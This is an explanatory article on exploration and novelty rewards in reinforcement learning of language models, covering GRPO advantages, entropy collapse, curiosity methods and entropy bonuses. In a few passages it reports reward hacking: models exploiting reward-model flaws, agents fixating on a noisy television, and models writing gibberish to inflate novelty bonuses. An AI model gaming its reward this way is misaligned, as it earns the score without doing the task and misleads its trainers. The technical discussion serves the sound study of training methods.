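# Novelty and curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning of language models

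## Background: how language models are trained by reward, and what an exploration incentive is

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it late in training. A well-known weakness of reinforcement learning is that a learner gets better only at things it happens to try. An exploration incentive is any addition to training that pushes the learner to try more things. Researchers have worked on such incentives for simulated agents and video games since about 1990, and have been adapting them to language models since 2023.

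### From prompt to update

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then on example requests with good responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

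The survey also applies the older terms of reinforcement learning to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far. The action is the next token, and the policy, the rule that picks actions, is the language model itself. Adding a token to a text has an entirely predictable result, so all the randomness comes from the model's probabilities. The reward normally arrives only once, at the end.

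In each training step, the trainer takes a prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem, and has the model answer it several times. Each complete answer, including the reasoning, is called a rollout. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens in high-scoring rollouts become more probable and tokens in low-scoring ones less probable. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated model.

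For mathematics, the scorer can be a short program that compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it can run tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When no program can check the answer, as with a condolence letter, developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which response people would prefer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large RLVR run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the response followed a required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking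 in large-scale training, where a model exploits flaws in the reward model to raise its score without doing the task better.

### The advantage

A reward of 1 on a problem the model always solves is no news. Training algorithms therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a rollout did than expected. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the expectation comes from the other rollouts for the same prompt. With $G$ rollouts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

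$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their mean.

If two of four rollouts are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1. Every token in a correct rollout gets the same +1, including tokens in pointless detours. If only one of the four is correct, the mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58.

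When all four fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to compare. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of GRPO's update on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$. The update is strongest when half the rollouts are correct and zero when all are correct or all are wrong. They calculated that on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong and so produce no update.

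This affects hard problems most. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight rollouts all fail about two times in three ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), and training then skips a problem the model could have learned from. According to Bay and Yearick, such a problem needs a group size of 69 for an update with 95% of its ideal strength, while DeepSeek used 16.

GRPO simplifies PPO (proximal policy optimization), from Schulman and colleagues' *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the text so far, and uses the predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token. The critic is typically about as large as the language model, so GRPO saves a great deal of memory by replacing it with a group average. Both algorithms clip their updates, which means they stop crediting changes in a token's probability beyond a set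 ratio of new to old. With the limit at 0.2, the objective gives no extra credit for raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one round. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not prevent them, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains.

Many versions also include a KL penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, often the model before reinforcement learning. PPO as used on language models subtracts the penalty from the reward for each token, while GRPO puts it directly into the training objective. The penalty helps prevent over-optimisation of a flawed reward model, but it also keeps the model's behaviour close to the reference copy's. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *AgentMath* (2025) both describe training without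 the penalty, specifically to allow more exploration. This is perhaps the simplest way to encourage exploration, since it only requires removing a constraint.

### Policy entropy, and the cost of repeating what works

To say whether a model is still exploring, researchers need a number for how open its choices are. The usual one is policy entropy:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gives it as the next token. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The first contributes 0.095 and the other two 0.150 each, for a total of about 0.39 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10 nats, and a certain choice gives zero.

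Reward training tends to lower entropy because it raises the probability of outputs that have just succeeded. If the most likely token in the example climbs from 0.9 to 0.98 and the other two fall to 0.01 each, entropy drops to 0.11 nats. The share of rollouts that take one of the other two tokens falls from one in ten to one in fifty. With fewer such rollouts, training is less likely to reveal whether those tokens lead to success, and so less likely to raise their probabilities again.

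This does harm when the favoured method is not the best one, because GRPO reinforces methods according to their current results. In an invented example, a model produces eight rollouts for one problem. Six use a familiar method, and four of those are correct. Two use an unfamiliar method that would be stronger after some practice, and both fail. Half the group is correct, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The familiar method gets four +1s and two −1s, so it becomes more likely, while the unfamiliar one gets two −1s and becomes less likely. After a few such updates, the model rarely tries the unfamiliar method, so it never gets the practice that would have made that method work.

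Reinforcement-learning textbooks describe a dilemma between exploration, which means trying new actions, and exploitation, which means repeating actions already known to earn reward. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *CDE* that current RLVR leans heavily toward exploitation. They point to entropy collapse, an early, sharp fall in policy entropy after which the model tries almost nothing new. Longer solutions are also harder to find, because, as Yang and colleagues note, the probability of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the number of steps in it. If each step goes right 90% of the time, a 20-step solution succeeds about 12% of the time and a 50-step solution about 0.5%.

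Raising a setting called temperature makes the draw more random by flattening the probabilities before each token is drawn. But the extra randomness has no direction, and it soon damages long answers. In a later stage of the R1 training, DeepSeek had to lower the temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text.

### Curiosity before language models

Researchers who trained agents on mazes and video games had met this difficulty long before. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that became the standard test, points can lie hundreds of moves apart, and an agent that moves at random may never score at all. The common remedy was to change the reward. At time $t$ the agent receives

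$$r_t = e_t + i_t$$

where $e_t$ is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task, and $i_t$ is an intrinsic reward, which the learner computes from its own state or history.

Counting is the oldest kind of intrinsic reward still in regular use. If the agent has visited a situation $n$ times, it receives $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$, so under the second formula the first visit is worth 1 and the hundredth 0.1. This works on a small board, but on a screen full of pixels almost no situation occurs twice, so researchers turned to pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a screen is from its resemblance to earlier ones. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared exploration methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A pseudo-count bonus reached 5,000 points and matched newer methods, while plain random exploration did poorly.

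A second approach, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, rewards surprise. The agent carries a model that predicts what will happen next, and its reward is the size of the model's error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, revived the idea for modern neural networks with the formula

$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

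Here $s_{t+1}$ is the next screen, $\phi$ is a network that condenses a screen into a list of features, $\hat{\phi}$ is the prediction of the next screen's features from the current screen and the agent's action, and $\eta$ is a scaling factor. As the agent becomes familiar with a place, its predictions improve and the reward shrinks toward zero, so it can earn more by going elsewhere.

The effect can be large. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed agents in a nine-room maze with a single reward in the farthest room. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The group also trained agents on curiosity alone, and these collected more points than a randomly acting agent in about three quarters of the Atari games, though some did worse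 than random. The researchers suggested that curiosity succeeded because designers lay out games so that a player who looks for new things gets ahead. Other environments may not be designed this way.

The best-known problem with using prediction error as a reward is the noisy-television problem. An agent can get stuck watching a television that shows static, because no amount of experience makes the next frame predictable, so the error and the reward never fall. Pathak and colleagues credit the example to Schmidhuber and add another, leaves moving in a breeze. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze, with an action that changed the channel. It drastically slowed learning, although some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies television-watching as reward hacking, which seems right because the agent earns the full bonus without learning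 anything.

Pathak and colleagues had tried to prevent this through their choice of features. They trained the network $\phi$ on a side task, guessing from two successive screens which action the agent had taken between them. This task does not train $\phi$ to encode things the agent cannot influence, which solves the problem with the leaves. The method fails once the agent holds the remote control, because the static then depends on its actions.

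*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in the world, a predictor without the information or capacity for the job, and a training process that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first is a reason to explore. The method takes a network with random, frozen weights and trains a second network to copy its output on the screens the agent sees. The copying error is the reward. The frozen network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the second and third causes no longer apply. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. But in a test in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), where the agent could switch on a screen of fresh static at any moment, even this method gave its highest rewards to the static, probably because every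 frame was a new picture to the copying network.

Schmidhuber's own answer, also from 1991, was to reward learning progress, meaning the amount by which the agent's predictions improve, whatever their absolute error. Static gives the agent no reward because its predictions of static never improve. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the change as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

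A small experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares Schmidhuber's surprise and learning-progress rewards on a grid where half the cells show a fixed, learnable pattern and the rest show random noise. After 35,000 steps, the agent with the surprise reward had an average prediction error of 7.11 on the learnable cells, no better than the lowest possible error on pure noise (about 7.07). The agent with the learning-progress reward had an error of 2.94.

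The idea has been used less than that result might suggest, because measuring progress takes a lot of computation. It requires knowing how good the predictor was before and after each experience, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do this at scale.

### Where an incentive can enter language-model training

All of this applies to language models, with one large difference. A game agent explores a world outside itself, whereas a language model solving a mathematics problem produces its whole "world" token by token. Researchers have defined what counts as a new place in different ways, partly according to where in the training loop they put the incentive.

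It can go into the training objective (the loss, in the field's jargon). The trainer adds policy entropy, multiplied by a small coefficient $c_H$, to whatever the algorithm already maximises:

$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + c_H\,\mathcal{H}$$

This is an entropy bonus, which PPO-style training has used for years. It rewards the model for spreading probability over several tokens. Dai and colleagues point out that the bonus does not depend on which token the model drew. At the position with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.39 nats whether the model drew the most likely token or an unlikely one, and whether the answer was right or wrong.

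An incentive in the reward, by contrast, depends on which tokens the model samples. A novelty bonus adds to the score of a rollout that is improbable, rare or unlike the others. The perplexity bonus, for instance, is the average surprise, $-\ln p$, over the rollout's tokens. At the same position, the most likely token contributes 0.11 and either of the unlikely ones 3.0. The average of these values, weighted by each token's probability, is again 0.39. Entropy is therefore the average surprise over everything the model could have written, while the perplexity bonus counts only the surprise of what it did write.

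The advantage formula can give a small novelty bonus as much weight as a correct answer. If one of the correct rollouts in the earlier group, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, gets a bonus of 0.2, the advantages change from +1, +1, −1, −1 to about +1.17, +0.81, −0.99, −0.99, which mildly favors the more unusual of the two correct answers. If all four rollouts are wrong and one gets the 0.2 bonus, the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the advantages are about +1.73 for that rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. A group with one correct answer and no bonus has the same advantages. A bonus of 0.02 would also produce them, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's size. Unless the trainer caps the bonus or discards unanimous groups, novelty alone determines the direction of the update on problems the model cannot yet solve.

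The noisy television problem also affects language models, because they can generate improbable gibberish themselves. Yang and colleagues warn that when a bonus rewards improbable tokens, a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text. They also criticize most current methods for working at the level of single tokens, because a model can then produce many differently worded rollouts that all follow the same plan.

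Finally, trainers can influence exploration through the choice of tasks. Yang and colleagues treat this as an indirect kind of exploration, since the prompts determine what the rollouts are about. According to Bay and Yearick's result, a prompt that the model solves about half the time produces the strongest updates, and one it always or never solves produces none. Some trainers therefore move from easy problems to hard ones as the model's success rate rises.

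Difficulty alone is a weak criterion for choosing tasks, however. A program can generate endless arithmetic problems with new numbers, many of them at the right level, and a model could keep improving at them for a long time without learning much that is useful. Researchers therefore use interestingness judges, which are language models asked which of the available tasks a person would find interesting.

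## Recognising entropy collapse

A model's policy entropy should fall as it learns. Once it has found that substitution always solves a certain kind of equation, for example, it has no reason to keep giving other methods a tenth of its probability. Entropy collapse looks much the same at first, but on problems the model cannot yet solve, a model that has converged healthily still varies its attempts, while a collapsed one repeats the same attempt, which leaves nothing new to reward. Because no single number distinguishes the two cases, trainers check the entropy curve first, then the variety of answers to a single prompt, and then how the average success rate compares with the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

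### The entropy curve

Training software can log entropy at every step, averaged over the tokens of the current rollouts. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked this average in RLVR runs on 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each run lasted 2,400 updates and used mathematics and coding problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 updates. By update 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so entropy and accuracy changed very little in the last two thirds of training.

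A steep early drop in entropy is a reason to look further, but it does not prove harm on its own, since accuracy was climbing just as steeply. A curve that levels off does not mean that the model has recovered, either. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) traces the plateau in GRPO runs to a near balance between updates that lower entropy and updates that raise it, which can occur when the model has hardly any variety left.

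Average entropy also doesn't show which tokens lost entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", consistently have higher entropy than other tokens, and that models tend to check and correct themselves where entropy is high. Because these words make up a small part of any solution, a model could lose most of its entropy at them while the average fell only a little.

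High entropy can also be misleading. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes one run in which entropy stayed high but accuracy rose and fell because the model's exploration was undirected.

### Different answers and different strategies

A more direct test is to ask the same question many times and compare the answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) samples 32 completions per question, extracts the final answer from each, and computes the entropy of the answer frequencies. If 16 completions give one answer and two other answers get eight each, the entropy is 1.04 nats. If all 32 agree, it is zero. Low answer entropy is desirable when the shared answer is correct, so the measure is most useful on problems that the model gets wrong.

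Two completions can reach the same final answer by different proofs, and two others can use the same proof in different words. Comparing the wording is a simple substitute for comparing the proofs. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the short word sequences in a model's responses were unique throughout four GRPO runs with different entropy settings. This share followed policy entropy closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean that the two always rise and fall in the same order). Entropy is therefore a fair guide to variety of wording. Variety of ideas is harder to count, since someone must first decide which solutions use the same strategy.

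*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) supplies a useful piece of bookkeeping for that. It splits the entropy of a model's strategies, $H(S)$, into two parts:

$$H(S) = H(S \mid Q) + I(S;Q)$$

The entropy of a model's strategies across questions has two parts. The first is the spread of strategies within a single question, and the second measures how much the choice of strategy depends on the question. Suppose a model knows one algebraic and one geometric method, and half of its questions suit each. If it chooses by coin toss every time, the first part is 0.69 nats and the second is zero. If it learns to match the method to the question, as it should in healthy convergence, the first part falls to zero and the second rises to 0.69. If it uses algebra for everything, both parts are zero. Measuring only the first part would show the same fall in the last two cases.

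A model can lose diversity without any drop in accuracy. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a toy experiment with a small set of possible outputs, three of them correct. The model already preferred one of the correct outputs, so GRPO sampled it more often than the other two and gave it larger updates. This made it more likely still, until it had almost all the probability. All three correct outputs earned the same reward, so the reward did nothing to counter the narrowing.

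### Mean@k and pass@k

The third check needs only the right-or-wrong scores of $k$ samples per problem. Mean@k is the average success rate over the samples. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of the $k$ samples solves. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the expected mean@k is $p$ and the expected pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its mean@16 and pass@16 are both 50%. Another has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so its mean@16 is 10%, but its pass@16 is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. The first model is better for a user who wants one reliable answer, but a trainer may well prefer the second. With 16 rollouts per prompt, about 81% of the second model's groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, which GRPO needs to compute an update. Each of the first model's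 groups is all correct or all incorrect, so GRPO cannot improve it.

A shrinking gap between pass@k and mean@k is not bad in itself, since a model that solved every problem on every attempt would have no gap. In healthy convergence, the gap closes because mean@k rises toward pass@k as the model becomes reliable on problems it used to solve by luck. In collapse, pass@k falls because the model has stopped making the attempts that occasionally worked.

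Experiments by Jin and colleagues show both movements. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with GRPO and then took 64 samples per problem. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Model | Entropy | Mean@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| About 17,000 problems, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
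| Same problems, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 616 similar problems, one update per batch | 0.02 | 45.1% | 69.6% |

The first training run lost two thirds of its entropy and improved on both measures, so it looks like ordinary learning. The last two runs lost nearly all of their entropy. They have the best mean scores in the table, so anyone who watched only average accuracy would choose one of them, but the number of problems they solve at least once is lower. The differences are small, and two of the five tests have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score on either test by 3.3 points.

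The same model shows a clearer loss outside mathematics. On a test of following written instructions, the first training run raised mean@64 from 22.7% to 30.2% but lowered pass@64 from 80.5% to 72.9%. Although the model was trained only on mathematics, its attempts at this unrelated task became more reliable and less varied.

Pass@k always rises with $k$, so scores at different $k$ are not comparable. Guessing also inflates it, and random answers on a four-option multiple-choice test would reach a pass@16 of 99%. A collapse can also show up in the mean success rate instead of pass@k. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studied models that had gone through different amounts of training on worked examples before GRPO. The low-entropy models produced near-identical completions across a group of eight, and their single-try success fell toward zero.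 The paper's measure of how many problems remained solvable changed much less, so the models could still produce correct solutions but hardly ever sampled them. GRPO widened the entropy gap between the models with the least and most prior training on worked examples. In one comparison, the ratio was 4.3 at step 10 and 12.3 by step 400.

### Why reward training lowers entropy

Cui and colleagues explain the fall through the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. Covariance is a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. For one update with learning rate $\eta$ at a given point $s$ in the text, their result is

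$$\Delta \mathcal{H}(s) \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(a \mid s),\; \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of token $a$ and $A(s,a)$ its advantage. The minus sign carries the argument. If the tokens that the model already favours also have the higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

In the earlier position with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, suppose the likely token has an advantage of +0.1 and the other two −0.9 each, so that the average advantage is zero. The covariance is then about +0.035. The update raises the likely token's score and lowers the others', which sharpens the distribution. If the signs are reversed, so that the rare tokens have the positive advantage, the covariance is about −0.035 and entropy rises by as much as it fell in the first case.

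A competent model's likely answers are mostly correct, so the first case is the common one. To check this, the group trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treated each whole answer as a single action, and computed the covariance within each prompt's group of rollouts. The covariance was large at the start, while entropy was dropping fastest, then shrank but stayed positive throughout. It was also higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. Much of the early fall in entropy therefore comes from the model becoming surer of answers it already tended to get right. This is healthy, but the downward pressure on entropy continues afterwards and becomes a problem.

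A very small share of tokens accounts for most of the downward pressure on entropy. At the first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The researchers' remedy was to restrict updates on these high-covariance tokens. Restricting between 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens completely changed the entropy curve.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same link between advantage and log-probability, and adds that repeated updates on one batch of rollouts amplify the collapse. Jin and colleagues also found that final entropy was lower with more updates per batch, at 0.12 with one, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four.

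Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, accept the direction of the effect but dispute the formula. They argue that the covariance estimate wrongly assumes that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. On three models, they found correlations of only roughly 0 to 0.05 between the change in entropy it predicted and the measured change. Their own formula reached about 0.4, or 0.6 to 0.7 for rank correlation. It makes a token's effect depend on whether the token's probability is above or below $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$, which is about 0.67 at the example position.

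| | Token in a correct answer | Token in an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Low probability | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Entropy collapses when the two cells where it falls outweigh the two where it rises. The original check averaged over many prompts and compared the shapes of two curves over a whole run. This is an easier test than predicting individual changes, which may be why the two groups reached very different conclusions. Even the better formula leaves much of the variation unexplained. Both formulas assume that each token's score can be adjusted independently, but a real network shares its parameters among all tokens.

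Whichever formula is right, rewarding correct answers mainly strengthens tokens that are already likely, and punishing wrong answers mainly weakens them, because those tokens appear in most rollouts. Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained on correct rollouts alone and stayed high when they trained on incorrect ones alone. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when training only on tokens with positive advantages (final entropy 0.015) or only on tokens with negative advantages (0.88). Both runs had lower mean accuracy than ordinary GRPO, so neither extreme is a good way to train.

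### Does lost entropy cap performance?

The best-known claim of Cui and colleagues is that a model trades entropy for reward along a predictable curve. In runs without any control of entropy, validation accuracy $R$ followed

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. With invented values of $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.9$, accuracy is 17% at an entropy of 0.6, 36% at 0.3 and 46% at 0.1. At zero entropy it is 50%, or $b - a$, and the model has nothing left to spend.

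For the Qwen2.5 models, the curve's constants, estimated from the first 36 training steps, predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three training algorithms that compute advantages differently produced the same curve. The constants also changed smoothly with model size, so small models could be used to forecast the performance of larger ones.

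A formula that closely fits accuracy to entropy does not show that one causes the other. In a run with no entropy control, accuracy rises quickly and then flattens while entropy falls quickly and then flattens, and a formula with two constants can fit many pairs of curves with those shapes. Jin and colleagues tested for a causal link by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and ended higher than in the run without the bonus, so the accuracy gains did not require entropy to collapse.

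They also compared the 14 training methods and settings central to this debate with several others, and final entropy was a poor guide to average accuracy. Five of their runs on the full data ended with entropy below 0.03 and nine ended above 0.18. On the mathematics tests, mean@64 averaged 44.3% for the low-entropy runs and 44.2% for the high-entropy runs, while pass@64 averaged 70.2% and 73.5%. On this evidence, a model that loses entropy also loses some of its rare successes, but its typical performance changes little, at least for one 7-billion-parameter model over runs of this length. Cui and colleagues also saw no relationship between entropy and performance once they had intervened on entropy, and cautioned that their law may not be universal.

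*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers improved performance by deliberately minimising entropy, and it treats the causal link between entropy and performance as an open question. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and mean@64 during training ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on an instruction-following test. Falling entropy does accompany overconfidence in wrong answers, a separate problem with its own consequences for novelty bonuses.

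### Why a higher temperature is not enough

*SCOPE-RL* (2025) shows mathematically that raising the sampling temperature somewhat above 1 during an entropy collapse adds a component to the update that raises entropy. Entropy may still fall, but by less than it would have otherwise.

Raising the sampling temperature probably delays the collapse without preventing it. At the example position, once the likely token has reached a probability of 0.98, a temperature of 1.2 raises the share of unlikely draws from one in 50 to about one in 24. If training then pushes the likely token to 0.998, the same temperature gives one unlikely draw in about 160, which is three times as many as without it but far fewer than before the push. Temperature rescales the model's current probabilities, and reward training keeps changing them. To compensate, the trainer would have to keep raising the temperature, and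 high temperatures damage long answers.

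## Holding entropy up during training

An entropy bonus, unlike a higher temperature, changes the training objective. Its coefficient is around 0.001 in most of the experiments below. At that size the bonus has usually helped language models very little, and slightly larger coefficients have ruined the models.

### The plain bonus

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.005. By step 40 entropy had exploded. The model gave nearly equal probability to every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and wrote strings of unrelated tokens. A coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion. In the main comparison, mean accuracy over five mathematics tests was 44.5% with a plain entropy bonus and 44.2% without one.

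The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on the length of the answers. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO under different limits on answer length. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With short limits (512 tokens on MATH, 32 on Countdown), bonus coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 raised accuracy. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more on MATH, every coefficient they tried lowered it. On Countdown with a limit of 512 tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 64.1% to almost zero.

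Their explanation is that small errors compound. Suppose the bonus moves one ten-thousandth of the probability at each step onto tokens that make no sense there. A 512-token answer then has a 95% chance of containing no such token, but an 8,192-token answer has a 44% chance. This calculation assumes that any such token ruins the answer, which overstates the harm because a model can sometimes correct its mistakes.

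Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proved a bound on how far a bonus can pull a model from the best achievable reward. Part of the bound shrinks as training converges. The part that remains is

$$c_H\,\big(T \ln V - \ln N\big)$$

where $c_H$ is the coefficient, $T$ the maximum answer length, $V$ the vocabulary size and $N$ the number of optimal answers. The bias can therefore grow in proportion to length, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary. At one of Shen's own settings, a coefficient of 0.002 and answers of up to 3,072 tokens, the expression comes to about 73 if there is a single optimal answer. A right-or-wrong reward cannot exceed 1, so the bound shows which quantities matter without predicting how much accuracy a real run will lose.

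Shen also tested the bonus on a toy problem with 100,000 possible actions. It helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. A language model writing the next line of a proof is probably closer to the second case.

### Does the vocabulary's tail cause the damage?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, trace the problem to the tens of thousands of tokens that have almost no probability at any given position, known as the tail. Their argument starts from the fact that probabilities sum to 1, so at most $1/\delta$ tokens can have a probability of $\delta$ or more. At least $V - 1/\delta$ tokens must fall below it. Differentiating the entropy formula attaches a factor of $1 + \ln p$ to each token's probability, and for small probabilities this factor is large and negative. Adding up its size over the tail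 gives

$$\sum_{p(a)<\delta} \big|1+\ln p(a)\big| \;\ge\; \Big(V - \frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\,\big|1+\ln \delta\big|$$

Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. With $\delta = 0.0001$, at most 10,000 tokens lie above the threshold and at least 142,064 below it. Each token below the threshold has a factor of at least 8.21, so together their factors add up to at least about 1.17 million. The likely token in the earlier example, with a probability of 0.9, has a factor of 0.89. The sum recurs at every token of an answer, so the group argues that the misdirected pressure grows with both answer length and vocabulary size.

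The calculation leaves out a step, however. Training does not set probabilities directly. The network produces a score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The effect of token $a$'s logit $z_a$ on entropy is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial z_a} = -\,p(a)\,\big(\ln p(a) + \mathcal{H}\big)$$

The factor $p(a)$ makes the push shrink along with the token's probability. At the position with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the bonus pushes the likely token's logit down with a strength of 0.26 and each of the other two up with 0.13. If there were also 150,000 tokens with a probability of one in a billion each, their factors would sum to nearly 3 million, but the combined push on their logits would be only about 0.003. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their sum a diagnostic and noting that the missing term is generally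 small for tail tokens. They do not claim that the update must diverge.

The tail could still cause an explosion, because most of the available entropy lies there. Three equally likely sensible tokens give 1.10 nats, while an even spread over the whole vocabulary gives 11.9. With 95% of the probability on one token and the other 5% spread evenly over 150,000 tokens, entropy is 0.79 nats, more than an even split between two sensible tokens gives (0.69). At that point the combined push on the tail has grown from 0.003 to about 0.7. A bonus might therefore have little effect for a long time, then drive entropy up uncontrollably once something else in training has raised the tail's probability. That would fit the narrow gap between a harmless coefficient and one that ruins training.

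Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of the tail of improbable tokens directly, on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Without an entropy bonus, the model scored 57.92% on the 2024 AIME. A bonus over the full vocabulary lowered this to 53.23%, and a bonus restricted to the most probable tokens gave 58.13%. This suggests that the tail causes the harm, and that a bonus without it has almost no benefit. Eight attempts at 30 problems make 240 answers, but neither 53.23% nor 58.13% is a possible share of 240. Both are possible shares of 960, so the group may have scored these two models on more attempts than the first.

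### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

Trust region entropy (TRE), a method from Huang and colleagues, addresses the problem with the tail by measuring entropy over plausible tokens only. One version keeps the two most probable tokens at each position, and the other keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least 99%. Both versions rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and reward the entropy among them. At the example position, the two-token version rescales 0.9 and 0.05 to 0.947 and 0.053, which gives 0.21 nats. The bonus puts no pressure on any other token.

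On a 7-billion-parameter model, the two-token version raised accuracy on MATH from 73.5% to 74.3%, and the 99% version raised accuracy on Countdown from 72.4% to 75.3%. Wider sets did worse on the smaller model. The ten-token version scored lower than the two-token version on Countdown, and the 99.9% version scored lower than the 99% version.

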